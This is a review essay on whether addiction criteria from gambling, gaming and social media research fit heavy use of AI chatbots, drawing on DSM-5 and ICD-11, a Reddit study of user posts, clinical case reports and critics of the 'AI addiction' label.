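# Behavioural addiction frameworks and dependence on AI chatbots: what transfers from gaming and social media, and what does not

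## Behavioural addiction and the ways people use chatbots

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity rather than a substance, marked by impaired control and lasting harm. Psychiatrists formally classed gambling this way first, and video gaming second. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some researchers, clinicians and lawmakers have described heavy use of chatbots in the same terms. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can converse about almost anything. People use them for help with tasks, for comfort and for company. It is an open question whether ideas developed for slot machines and online games describe these uses well, and the answer may differ between them.

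### From drugs to activities

In *The biopsychosocial approach to addiction* (2005), the psychologist Mark Griffiths argued against the long-standing view that addiction means taking drugs. Nearly all the dictionary and official definitions he collected defined it that way. By then, a growing number of researchers thought that people could become addicted to gambling, overeating, exercise, video games or work. The psychiatrist Isaac Marks had coined the phrase "non-chemical addictions" in 1990, as *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* recounts. Griffiths proposed judging whether a behaviour is an addiction by comparing it with the clinical criteria for established drug addictions. He also thought that a theory of addiction had to explain why many people become addicted to alcohol and very few to gardening. He attributed the difference to a combination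 of the rewards an activity gives and the surroundings in which people do it.

Official recognition came more slowly. Psychiatrists work from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) and the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The fourth edition of the DSM classified pathological gambling as an impulse-control disorder. In 2013, the fifth edition, DSM-5, moved it into the same category as substance addictions. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* treats this change as one step in a gradual widening of the concept of addiction. Health ministers approved the eleventh revision of the ICD, ICD-11, in May 2019. It includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

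Once gambling was classed as an addiction, researchers had a template for other activities. Much of the later work reworded the criteria for substance use disorders to fit one activity after another, which the field calls the "confirmatory approach". Its weakness is that anyone who looks for preoccupation in an absorbing hobby will find some.

### The criteria for gambling and gaming

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* requires at least four of nine signs within twelve months, along with significant impairment or distress, and a manic episode must not better explain the behaviour. Internet Gaming Disorder also has nine signs but requires at least five, and DSM-5 includes it only as a condition for further study. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Internet Gaming*, it covers games played online with others or alone. In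 ICD-11, gaming disorder is a full diagnosis with a short list of required features. The table compares the three.

| Sign | Gambling disorder (DSM-5) | Internet Gaming Disorder (DSM-5) | Gaming disorder (ICD-11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with the activity | One of nine | One of nine | Optional, as urges or cravings |
| Tolerance | One of nine (larger bets) | One of nine (more time) | Optional |
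| Withdrawal | One of nine | One of nine | Optional |
| Failed attempts to cut down | One of nine | One of nine | Impaired control is required |
| Use to relieve bad moods | One of nine | One of nine | Not listed |
| Lying about the extent | One of nine | One of nine | Not listed |
| A relationship, job or opportunity lost or at risk | One of nine | One of nine | Counts towards the required distress or impairment |
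| Chasing losses | One of nine | Not listed | Not listed |
| Relying on others for money | One of nine | Not listed | Not listed |
| Giving up other activities | Not listed | One of nine | Rising priority is required |
| Continuing despite problems | Not listed | One of nine | Required |
| Threshold | Any four | Any five | All required features |

Gambling and gaming share seven of the nine signs. The gaming list replaces the two gambling signs about money with two about lost interests and continued play, so it already adapts an older list to a new activity.

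The "any five of nine" rule allows 256 different combinations of symptoms, and two players can both qualify while having only one symptom in common. The ICD-11 rule instead requires every player to have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue or escalate it despite harm. The pattern normally has to last about twelve months. Tolerance and withdrawal, the two signs most closely tied to drugs, are additional features that a clinician may or may not see.

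A small difference in WHO's wording could matter a good deal for chatbots. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* require significant impairment of functioning, but the fuller diagnostic text, which Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens (2026) reproduce for family doctors in *Gaming disorder*, accepts either significant distress or impairment. Someone who is distressed by a habit but keeps up at work and at home would not meet the first requirement but could meet the second.

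Hadinata and colleagues also give a teaching case of a 22-year-old law student who meets all the essential criteria. He takes up the online game World of Warcraft after a breakup. At first he plays only with friends and keeps up his hiking and basketball. Later he finds it hard to stay away from the game, plays alone, sleeps less, misses classes and fails exams. During a week he records in a diary, he plays until six in the morning on two nights and turns down an invitation to go out. He is also drinking heavily, and Hadinata and colleagues want that assessed separately, along with his mood and his grief over the breakup.

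It is less clear than it seems whether DSM-5 or ICD-11 has the stricter criteria. In the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Gaming disorder and tips for parents* (2019), Griffiths suggests that DSM-5 is stricter. But *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* found that almost 20% of participants who reported five or more of the nine DSM-5 signs had not jeopardised anything important through their use. Jeopardy is the sign closest to the impairment criterion in ICD-11. So although the DSM-5 list is longer, a person can meet its criteria without much visible damage.

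Estimates of how many people have a gaming problem vary widely. One study of adults in four Western countries, summarised by the American Psychiatric Association, found that 0.3 to 1.0% of the general population might qualify for Internet Gaming Disorder. Hadinata and colleagues cite a 2023 systematic review that gives a global figure of 5%, with a range of 0.8 to 17%. Differences in criteria and questionnaires probably account for some of that spread, which is a reason to be cautious about any prevalence figure for a newer and less settled condition.

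### The components model

Researchers who study activities outside the manuals often use a shorter scheme, the components model. Griffiths developed it from earlier work by Iain Brown and set it out in 2005, both in the article already mentioned and in *A 'components' model of addiction within a biopsychosocial framework* (2005). It has six parts, and a gamer might show them like this:

- Salience: the activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour. A player sits through dinner planning the next raid.
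- Mood modification: the activity reliably changes how the person feels. A player logs on after every argument because the game numbs the upset.
- Tolerance: more and more of the activity is needed for the same effect. An hour used to be satisfying, and now it takes five.
- Withdrawal: unpleasant states follow when the activity stops or shrinks. The internet goes down for a weekend and the player becomes irritable and cannot sleep.
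- Conflict: the activity damages relationships, work, study or other interests, or sets the person against themselves. A player misses a sister's wedding for a tournament, or wants to stop and cannot.
- Relapse: old patterns return after a period of control. A player quits for six months, tries one match, and within a week is back to playing all night.

Griffiths holds that all six components must be present for a behaviour to count as an addiction. By this standard, someone who stops playing without ill effects, or whose playing conflicts with nothing else in their life, may play excessively but is not addicted. He distinguishes addiction from healthy enthusiasm by whether the activity takes away from a person's life or adds to it.

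Some of the parts have been measured, at least for gambling. In one of Griffiths's experiments, the heart rates of regular and occasional slot-machine players rose by about 22 beats a minute during play. The regular players' rates began to fall as soon as they stopped, while the occasional players' rates stayed up. He read this as tolerance, since the regular players would have to play faster or more often to keep the same excitement. Griffiths also noted an exception to salience. Smokers can smoke while doing other things, so cigarettes need not fill their thoughts until a long flight makes smoking impossible. He called this "reverse salience". People who keep a chatbot open beside their work all day could plausibly show the same pattern.

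The model is easy to apply to new behaviours, perhaps too easy. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* applied it to people who overuse decongestant sprays and found that it fitted. Nose spray may be addictive, or the model's six headings may be so broad that they fit many problems with little else in common.

### Where social media and chatbots stand in the manuals

Neither manual recognises social media addiction or chatbot addiction as a separate disorder. Gambling disorder is still the only behavioural addiction fully recognised in the current American edition, DSM-5-TR, a text revision published in 2022. The proposed gaming condition explicitly excludes general internet use, social media and smartphones.

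The section on addictive behaviours in WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) lists gambling disorder, gaming disorder, "other specified" disorders due to addictive behaviours, and unspecified cases. Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that clinicians might consider problematic social media use under the "other specified" heading. *Validation of the english assessment of criteria for specific internet-use disorders (ACSID-11)* notes the same proposal but adds that evidence on the specific features of such a disorder is still insufficient, and researchers still dispute whether gaming criteria suit social media.

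The nose-spray article sets out three tests that Brand and colleagues have proposed for including a behaviour under that heading. Evidence must show that the behaviour is clinically relevant and impairs daily life. Existing theories of addiction must describe and explain it. Evidence must also suggest that it involves the same mechanisms as other addictions. Chatbot use does not yet clearly meet even the first test. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviewed the literature up to January 2026 and found it limited, mostly made up of surveys at a single point in time, and without clinical correlates. He does not present chatbot addiction as an established diagnosis, and he confirms that neither manual includes it.

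Researchers do not agree on what the diagnosis would be, either. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* states that AI addiction is widely regarded as an emerging subtype of behavioural addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) think the phenomenon is real, but they report in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that it has no consensus definition, and that different teams borrow theirs from behavioural addiction in general, technology addiction or social media addiction.

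No change looked imminent in 2026. On its page for the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)*, the American Psychiatric Association announced updates from September 2025 and invited comment on one new proposal, on autism. The association plans a new edition, which it intends to update regularly as a "living document", according to Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026). If good evidence for a chatbot disorder arrived, the disorder might therefore enter the manual sooner than gaming did.

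### Addiction, dependence, reliance and habit

The literature uses several words for heavy chatbot use as though they were interchangeable. A manager who drafts every email with a chatbot has a habit if opening it has become automatic and a day without it causes no trouble. If the manager counts on it to get the work done, that is reliance, which becomes over-reliance when the manager delegates more than the system's accuracy or their own skills warrant. Dependence is the better word if the manager feels unable to cope without it. Addiction requires more than any of these, namely that the manager has lost control over the use and continues despite lasting harm.

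Dependence on chatbots takes two forms. Instrumental dependence is reliance on a chatbot for thinking, deciding and getting tasks done. Relational dependence is reliance on it as a companion or socially meaningful partner. A widow who talks to the same chatbot character every night may be relationally dependent on it without relying on it for tasks or decisions.

Vasiliu ranks the terms by severity in a pyramid, with problematic use (use that involves impairment or distress) at the base, dependence (a felt need for the chatbot) above it, and addiction at the top. The ranking is not quite consistent, because he says that dependence includes problematic use but also that a dependent person need not have lost control or suffered any clear impairment. A contented, well-functioning user who feels a need for the chatbot would then count as dependent without showing problematic use. It seems better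 to treat dependence and harm as separate questions.

Medical usage adds to the confusion, because "substance dependence" is a serious diagnosis in ICD-11. A reader who sees "AI dependence" in a headline may well imagine something much worse than a survey has measured. Partly for this reason, Montag, Yang and colleagues (2025) prefer "over-reliance" in *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*. They think that focusing only on addiction is too narrow for understanding how people use LLMs, and they want researchers to also study how constantly handing cognitive tasks to machines affects human thinking.

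The mixing of terms also affects how researchers design studies. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a scoping review of research on problematic AI use, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence. Only three measured it as an emotional relationship. The other five used addiction frameworks, although they were examining something related to attachment.

Attachment has a stricter meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. It is a bond in which someone seeks closeness, comfort and security from a figure and is distressed by separation. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, in which the reviewers applied this definition. They found personally meaningful connections, but not enough evidence to establish either true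 attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Because the studies are few and the reviewers do not present them as exhaustive, this result is better read as a gap in the evidence than as proof that such bonds never form.

### Three uses of chatbots

"Chatbot use" covers activities with little in common. People use chatbots for task help, such as writing an essay, fixing code, planning a trip or looking something up. They also use them for emotional support when they are anxious, sad or in need of reassurance, and for simulated companionship, in which the chatbot plays a continuing part in the user's life as a friend, partner or fictional character. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are companion chatbots sold for friendship, romance or role-play, while others, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose assistants.

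Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) estimates that 27% of US adult internet users make significant emotional or social use of AI. The figures are higher among young people. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had an AI companion and 68% had asked AI for advice, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

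The two surveys do not establish a trend because they cover different ages, countries and topics. "Advice" is also a vague category, since it includes questions about both a chemistry course and a breakup. Task help is even harder to isolate. Vasiliu cites more than 987 million users of generative chatbots worldwide, but that total covers every purpose. None of these numbers measures heavy use. A teenager who tried a companion app twice and one who talks to it for four hours a night can give the same survey answer.

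The type of product also doesn't determine how people use it. Vasiliu describes a man of 50 who used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for companionship. He gave it a female identity modelled on an idol he admired. Through daily role-play he ended up with five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them, which harmed his sleep and work. People move between other uses too. In a survey of students who used Replika, a companion app, 90% reported moderate to high social support from it, according to Dolan, and some described therapeutic relief. A person may ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter, mention being afraid of the interview, and stay to talk.

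How people use chatbots matters for the criteria because the same sign can mean different things in different uses. Someone who spends six hours a day with a chatbot could be a programmer at work or a lonely person filling the whole evening. Vasiliu makes a similar point about social networks, which public relations specialists have to use daily for work. Gaming rarely raises this problem because most people play for fun, and the time they spend usually comes out of other activities.

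### The four parts of a framework

Researchers who apply an addiction framework to chatbots bring over its diagnostic criteria, its explanation of what drives the behaviour, its questionnaires and its treatments. The criteria, such as the required features of gaming disorder, define who has a disorder. Griffiths traces addiction to the person's own vulnerabilities, the setting, and the structure of the activity, which in a slot machine includes the speed of play and the near misses. Questionnaires turn the criteria into scores. General practitioners can use the Ten-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Test for gaming, and Vasiliu found at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use, each with only a few studies behind it. Among treatments for gaming disorder, Hadinata and colleagues judge that cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on the thoughts and routines that keep a behaviour going,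 has the strongest evidence, though this evidence is still fairly weak compared with what exists for other conditions. They find too little evidence to recommend medication for gaming disorder alone.

These parts can succeed or fail separately. A therapist might help someone stop talking to a chatbot at three in the morning even if the gaming criteria misdescribe the problem. A questionnaire can give consistent scores and still fail to distinguish enthusiastic users from ill ones. Two people can show the same loss of control for different reasons, one because a game keeps offering new rewards and the other because nobody else is awake to talk to. Each part therefore needs its own evidence, gathered separately for task help, emotional support and companionship.

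## The view that existing addiction criteria fit chatbots

The ICD-11 definition of gaming disorder contains very little that is specific to games. If "using a chatbot" replaces "gaming", the requirements still make sense, and a clinician would still know what to ask. Researchers who think existing criteria fit chatbots believe that some users would meet all of them. They do not have to show that chatbots are addictive for most people, since most people who gamble or play video games never develop a disorder.

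This view depends on whether such users exist and whether their problems match the criteria closely enough to be useful. Shen and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts to find out in a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They were partly answering critics who see too little evidence of harm to call it addiction. They agree that researchers should not treat everyday behaviour as illness, but argue that undiagnosed problems also hurt people.

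### What 334 Reddit entries describe

Shen and colleagues studied Reddit, a site of topic forums where people write under pseudonyms, because they expected cases to be rare and thought people might write about them more honestly there than elsewhere. They took posts written between ChatGPT's release and the end of April 2025 from forums about AI, addiction and general advice. They used software to select up to 100 posts per forum whose wording was closest to a query about addiction, chatbots or both. The lead researcher screened these by hand, and the team added up to three of the most popular comments under each post.

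This produced 794 entries from 14 forums. Three coders kept 334 as relevant and labelled the symptoms, motives, product features and attempts to quit that the writers described. In the last round of joint coding, their agreement was 0.78 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Of the 334 entries, 197 described at least one symptom. The table gives the count for each symptom, overall and for each of the three types of addiction the team identified. An entry can appear in several rows, and the type columns do not add up to the total because some entries had no clear type.

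| Symptom | All entries with symptoms (197) | Escapist role-play (83) | Pseudosocial companion (58) | Epistemic rabbit hole (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 (55%) | 55 | 27 | 4 |
| Conflict | 63 (32%) | 28 | 19 | 6 |
| Trouble managing emotions | 47 (24%) | 14 | 21 | 2 |
| Relapse | 45 (23%) | 19 | 13 | 0 |
| Withdrawal | 38 (19%) | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Mood modification | 28 (14%) | 11 | 11 | 2 |
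| Cognitive change | 24 (12%) | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Personality change | 6 (3%) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dreams of relapsing | 2 (1%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of these symptoms come from Griffiths's components model: salience, conflict, relapse, withdrawal and mood modification. One writer reported all five. They reached for the chatbot whenever they tried to pick up an old hobby, and reinstalled the app each time they deleted it. Nothing else excited them any more, and doing anything else made their chest hurt. Only chatting relieved the stress.

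Another writer stayed up with chatbots until the early morning before work, stopped writing fan fiction and replaced dating with the chats. This person was too ashamed to tell anyone. A clinician who treats gaming disorder would find much of this familiar.

The two entries about dreams support the case a little. Both writers were trying to cut down and dreamed that they were using a chatbot again, and one woke up believing they had broken their abstinence. Researchers have studied similar dreams in people recovering from drug addiction.

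### The AI Genie and three patterns of use

Shen and colleagues attribute the appeal of chatbots to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Users can choose from almost unlimited topics, characters and conversations, and can tailor the replies just by typing a prompt. One person who had started countless stories with chatbots kept thinking about how to continue them.

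To explain how the pull becomes a habit, they use a general theory of addiction that D. F. Jacobs published in 1986. In this theory, an addiction persists through positive reinforcement, where the behaviour brings something pleasant, such as a conversation with an admired character, and negative reinforcement, where it removes something unpleasant, such as loneliness or stress. The Reddit users described both. This is a fair account of why someone returns to a chatbot, but it also covers many ordinary habits, such as taking a painkiller for a headache, which is negatively reinforced too. The theory therefore can't show that a particular user has an addiction, which has to be judged from the user's symptoms.

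Escapist role-play was the most common type, with 125 entries. People immerse themselves in fictional worlds they build with the chatbot, often with several characters. In 30 of these entries, the appeal was the chance to interact with favourite characters or celebrities, and in 22 it was escape from real life. Another 22 entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One of these writers had long struggled with it and found that Character.AI made it far more intense.

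The pseudosocial companion type had 86 entries. These users treated a chatbot as a friend, relative or partner, and 33 of them said an intimate relationship drew them in. Loneliness was mentioned in 23 entries. Five people used the chatbot as a free therapist, and three liked knowing that they could not hurt it. Trouble managing emotions was more common in this group than among role-players. One writer remembered crying over the time spent on something imaginary, but kept going because it felt good.

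Only 13 entries fitted the "epistemic rabbit hole" category, in which people keep asking questions until their duties or health suffer. These users often told themselves they were being productive. One reported brain fog and thought chatbots had harmed their attention more than any social network, because nothing else offered such a variety of new answers.

Sexual content appeared in 23 entries, but Shen and colleagues did not make it a fourth type because they saw it as one thing people do with chatbots and found no strong link between it and any single type.

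Role-play and companionship account for 211 of the 224 entries with a clear type, or 94%. The study therefore provides much more evidence on simulated companionship than on emotional support, which appears mainly in the five "free therapist" entries. It has almost none on people who rely on a chatbot to do their job. Even the rabbit hole entries are mostly about curiosity. Citing the study as evidence of addiction to AI in general overstates its findings.

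### What helped people cut down

In 79 entries, people rated a method they had tried for using chatbots less. The most common method was to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account. It helped in 13 entries and failed in 15.

Role-players reported more success with substitutes, calling them helpful in 18 of their 19 entries on the subject. Some found another outlet for the same interest, such as writing stories, drawing, gaming or role-playing with humans. Others took up hobbies. One suggested choosing a hobby that matched the characters, such as trying new recipes if the characters were chefs.

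Seven entries were about spending more time with real people. All four companion users found it helpful, and none of the three role-players did. Shen and colleagues suggest that different types of user need different help, which is plausible, since a lonely person lacks company and a role-player may not. But seven entries are too few to establish this, and nobody followed these people up to see whether they stayed off chatbots. Someone who replaces a chatbot with a video game may also become dependent on the game.

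### Problems with the Reddit evidence

The study's design made addiction easy to find. The team first searched for "AI", "chatbot" and "addiction", and later added terms such as "hooked", "dependence", "obsession" and "reliance". When choosing forums, they counted a post as relevant if it described chatbot use in a way consistent with Griffiths's account of behavioural addiction. They then used the same account to label symptoms, and concluded that the symptoms matched it. The sample would probably have missed someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day and thinks of it as a hobby, or as a way of coping with a divorce.

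The team also kept only people who said they had the problem themselves, because in an earlier round the coders had disagreed mostly about entries that discussed chatbot addiction in general. Agreement improved once they dropped those entries. But people use the word "addicted" loosely, and 137 of the 334 entries, about 41%, described no symptom. The coders came from computer science, and no clinician interviewed any of the writers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the work reflects how users describe their own experience, that Reddit may differ from other communities, and that choosing the top comments may have favoured popular opinions.

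For these reasons, the percentages do not measure how common addiction is among chatbot users. Nor do they reliably show how common each symptom is among people with a problem, since someone who writes a short post about reinstalling an app may not mention their other symptoms. An ICD-11 diagnosis also normally requires the pattern to last about twelve months, which a single post can rarely establish.

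Tolerance is a more specific problem. It is missing from the symptom counts, and Shen and colleagues state that they did not observe it in the traditional sense of needing more and more time for the same effect. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the university's account of the research, could easily leave readers thinking that all six components of behavioural addiction turned up, because it describes the team as checking posts against them. The search favoured people who talk about addiction, so it would be expected to find salience. The absence of tolerance is therefore more informative than the presence of salience.

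Shen and colleagues suggest that tolerance may look different with chatbots. They cite a 2017 study of gamers, who rarely described needing more time and talked more about wanting new rewards or experiences. In the Reddit entries, too, use tended to broaden, as people opened more conversations at once or turned to chatbots for more kinds of tasks and support. This could be a real form of tolerance, but it would be a risky criterion because satisfied users also broaden their use. A programmer who starts by asking a chatbot for help with code and later uses it to plan holidays has not necessarily lost control of their use.

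The team may also have missed something. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that qualitative studies of adolescents and young adults have described tolerance, along with relapse, withdrawal-like distress, and difficulty cutting down.

How much the gap matters depends on the criteria used. Griffiths requires all six components, so by his standard even the writer with five symptoms has not been shown to have an addiction. The WHO's ICD-11 criteria for gaming make tolerance optional but require impaired control. This study's "relapse" label, which covers people who could not cut down voluntarily, comes close to that requirement. The position is therefore better supported by the ICD-11 criteria than by the components model, although Shen and colleagues rely mainly on the latter.

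The study still shows that some people describe, in detail and with no obvious reason to invent them, repeated failures to stop using a chatbot and real damage to their sleep, work or relationships. Other teams have found similar accounts. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers one analysis that found signs of emotional dependence in Replika users' forum posts and another of posts about teenagers' over-reliance on Character.AI. All these studies rely on what people choose to post, so clinical examinations of patients would be better evidence.

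### Case reports and clinic data

Few such patients appear in the literature so far. The case Vasiliu describes, of a 50-year-old man with five virtual lovers, comes from *ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024), an article in the *Taiwanese Journal of Psychiatry*. The man had a history of depression but no earlier addictive tendencies. As treatment, and with his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the five lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and ruled out romantic themes. His condition gradually improved over the next ten days.

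The case is mixed evidence for addiction. His sleep and work suffered, and he ruminated and felt considerable stress. But he spent only about two hours a day with the chatbot, and he got better while continuing to talk to it. It would be odd for a gambler to recover by switching to a milder form of gambling. His trouble may have come more from infatuation than from chatbot use itself, and ten days is too short to tell whether the improvement lasted.

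A case from Venice looks more like a conventional addiction. In May 2026, the local public addiction service was treating a woman of about 20 for behavioural dependence on a chatbot, according to CiberCuba's *Doctors warn* (2026), which relays a report in the Italian newspaper *Il Gazzettino*. Her relationship with the chatbot had gradually cut her off from family and friends until she talked only to it. According to the headline, she was in hospital, but the article describes care from the addiction service. Laura Suardi, who heads the service, said that use becomes a problem when a person cannot manage it and it becomes their only frame of reference. Her description is close to impaired control and rising priority in ICD-11.

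Suardi called the case the tip of an iceberg, but the service's figures do not yet show many more like it. Its roughly 4,000 patients include this woman and six young adults with addictions to video games or smartphones. The case also appears in a database of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). But the OECD's *First Case of AI Addiction Treated in Venice* (2026) draws on press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the story. No public account describes her symptoms in enough detail to check them against the criteria.

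The most detailed case is also the hardest to classify. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a married 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was caring for a two-year-old who was often ill, felt pressure to return to a demanding job, and found her husband emotionally distant. She began talking to a chatbot about her marriage occasionally, and over several months this grew to several hours a day, often late at night. Her mood improved at first, but later she talked less to her husband, withdrew from other people and slept badly.

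Then she noticed that the chatbot's replies were strikingly similar to what she wished her husband would say, and she came to believe he was secretly writing them. This belief grew into a fear of being watched. Her doctors ruled out drugs and neurological illness. They treated her with antipsychotic medication, restored her sleep, explained how AI works, reduced her chatbot use and gave her psychotherapy. The psychosis faded over several weeks, though some of her marital problems remained.

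Treuer and Incze think a behavioural addiction framework helps explain how she got there. They point to her rising hours of use, which could reflect something like tolerance, and to her lost sleep and marital conflict. They also apply I-PACE (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution), a widely used model of internet-use disorders in which addictive use develops when a person's existing vulnerabilities interact with their emotions, biased thinking and weakened self-control. The developer's case fits the model fairly well. She was sensitive and avoided confrontation, and the relief she found in a chatbot made it easier to keep avoiding her husband.

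But she came to the clinic for psychosis. The report doesn't describe any failed attempt to stop using the chatbot or any distress when her doctors had her cut down, which would be the most useful evidence for judging whether she was addicted. Treuer and Incze also concede that the causation may be reversed, since people who are developing psychosis, or are just lonely, may seek out a chatbot. DSM-5 excludes a diagnosis of gambling disorder when a manic episode better explains the gambling, and an equivalent rule for chatbots might well exclude this patient.

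Some clinicians already treat patients' chatbot use as an addiction, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a Becker's Behavioral Health summary of accounts that *The New York Times* gathered from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One called the chatbot a patient's "meth". Most of the figures in the summary concern other problems, though. A psychologist in Tennessee, for example, counted seven patients in a year whose delusions had grown after long conversations with AI. Addiction and delusion can occur together, as they may have in the developer's case, but a count of patients with delusions doesn't measure how many were addicted.

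### Where to set the bar

Clinicians who see a likeness to addiction do not necessarily want a new diagnosis. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis*, a 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, likens free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples. It also says that many people take drugs for pleasure or performance without becoming addicted, while others use them compulsively, and that the same may be true of chatbots. The commentary goes too far in calling chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure", because chatbots of this kind were less than three years old at the time and some of the Reddit users had already reported cutting down.

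Yet the same commentary calls it "far too early" to add chatbot addiction to the DSM or ICD, because there are so few systematic studies. It advises clinicians to ask about chatbot use whenever a patient has new or worsening symptoms, and says they can take cues from treatments for other behavioural addictions when the use is compulsive.

Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, want researchers to test whether the WHO's criteria for gaming disorder can transfer to generative AI. They still regard the addiction question as open, and Montag had earlier preferred to speak of over-reliance. They want a high bar for impairment, under which the patient's life would have to suffer dramatically. Their hypothetical examples are someone whose romantic relationship ends because they fell in love with an AI, and someone who no longer trusts their own judgement,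 cannot work without AI and perhaps loses their job.

A standard that strict would exclude most of the people in the Reddit study. Only 63 of the 334 entries, or 19%, described conflict with other parts of life, and some of that conflict was neglected schoolwork or lost sleep. Lin's patient might not qualify either. Of the three patients, the woman in Venice is the most likely to meet the standard, but the least is known about her. People who hold this position accept these exclusions because a strict rule would leave a small group whose condition would be hard to dismiss as enthusiasm, and because it addresses the worry that psychiatrists will treat normal behaviour as disease.

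Vasiliu offers a looser guide for clinicians and researchers, and stresses that it is tentative. It lists loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. All but emotional reliance closely follow ICD-11. Emotional reliance resembles the DSM-5 criterion about using games to relieve bad moods. It fits dependence on companion chatbots better than dependence on AI for tasks, since an office worker who can't write a report without AI may feel nothing for it. Vasiliu requires only "several" of the features, so two clinicians could apply the list to the same patient and disagree.

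Other researchers have gone further and applied the DSM-5 criteria directly to generative AI, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* reports. Much of that work uses questionnaires, which have their own problems.

### The case for naming the problem

People who favour the addiction framework worry that without it, some patients will be missed or get too little care. Vasiliu warns against inflating diagnoses, but also against failing to recognise serious cases. Italian addiction clinics historically treated drug users, and Suardi credits two years of training on gaming and other behavioural dependencies with preparing the Venice staff for a patient like this one. A clinic that did not consider chatbot use part of its work might only have advised her to use her phone less. Suardi thinks that such limits are not enough by themselves, and that these patients need psychological and psychiatric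 care that also involves their families.

A recognised problem may also be easier to admit to. The fan fiction writer on Reddit hid their chatbot use for fear of judgement, and found the secrecy isolating too. If doctors routinely asked about chatbots, as the Psychiatric Times commentary recommends, some people like this writer would find it easier to bring up. Meanwhile, people are finding help elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that the self-help group Internet Addicts Anonymous already describes signs of addiction specific to AI, including compulsive use and disrupted relationships.

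These are good reasons to take such patients seriously, but weaker reasons to create a new diagnosis. The woman in Venice got help under the general heading of behavioural dependence, and Lin's patient got it from a psychiatrist when there were no agreed criteria. The label could even delay treatment. If clinic staff had seen only an addiction in the software developer, they might have taken away the chatbot and missed the psychosis.

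The argument for shared criteria is strongest in treatment research. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use, only approaches that clinicians might carry over from social media and internet addiction. To test these approaches, researchers need to define whom to enrol and what counts as recovery. If one team enrols anyone who feels too attached to a chatbot and another enrols only people who have lost a job or a partner, their results will be hard to compare. Gaming offers a precedent. Shen and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about whether gaming disorder deserved formal recognition but agree that the harms are worth investigating. The WHO's criteria, with the high bar for impairment that Montag and Becker suggest, would give chatbot trials a usable starting point even if later evidence showed that the condition was not an addiction.

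## The view that the addiction label is unjustified

By March 2025, little more than two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers had published at least four questionnaires for measuring addiction to it. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, consider this premature. They accept that some people use chatbots intensively or out of habit, but object to calling this an addiction before anyone has shown that it does the kind of damage an addiction does.

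### The argument against "ChatGPT addiction"

New technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly and daily life changed as a result, so Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are not surprised that researchers went looking for a ChatGPT addiction. Montag and colleagues mention the same pattern, from books to smartphones, though they accept that scientists and politicians can have genuine worries. This history is a reason to distrust early alarm, but it provides little evidence about chatbots themselves, because a real problem can still arise after many false alarms.

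All four questionnaires took their criteria from substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández compared this to diagnosing an addiction to dancing with the criteria for heroin addiction, according to Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), a Romanian newspaper report. If the criteria don't suit the activity, high scores can't show that anyone is addicted.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment before they call a behaviour addictive. If a man talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, the hours alone do not show that he is addicted. Researchers would need to know whether he has lost anything by it, such as a friendship or his savings, whether he has tried and failed to cut down, whether he is distressed, and whether he still gets through his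 work and looks after his children. This standard is stricter than the one in the WHO's fuller text on gaming disorder because it requires evidence of both distress and impairment.

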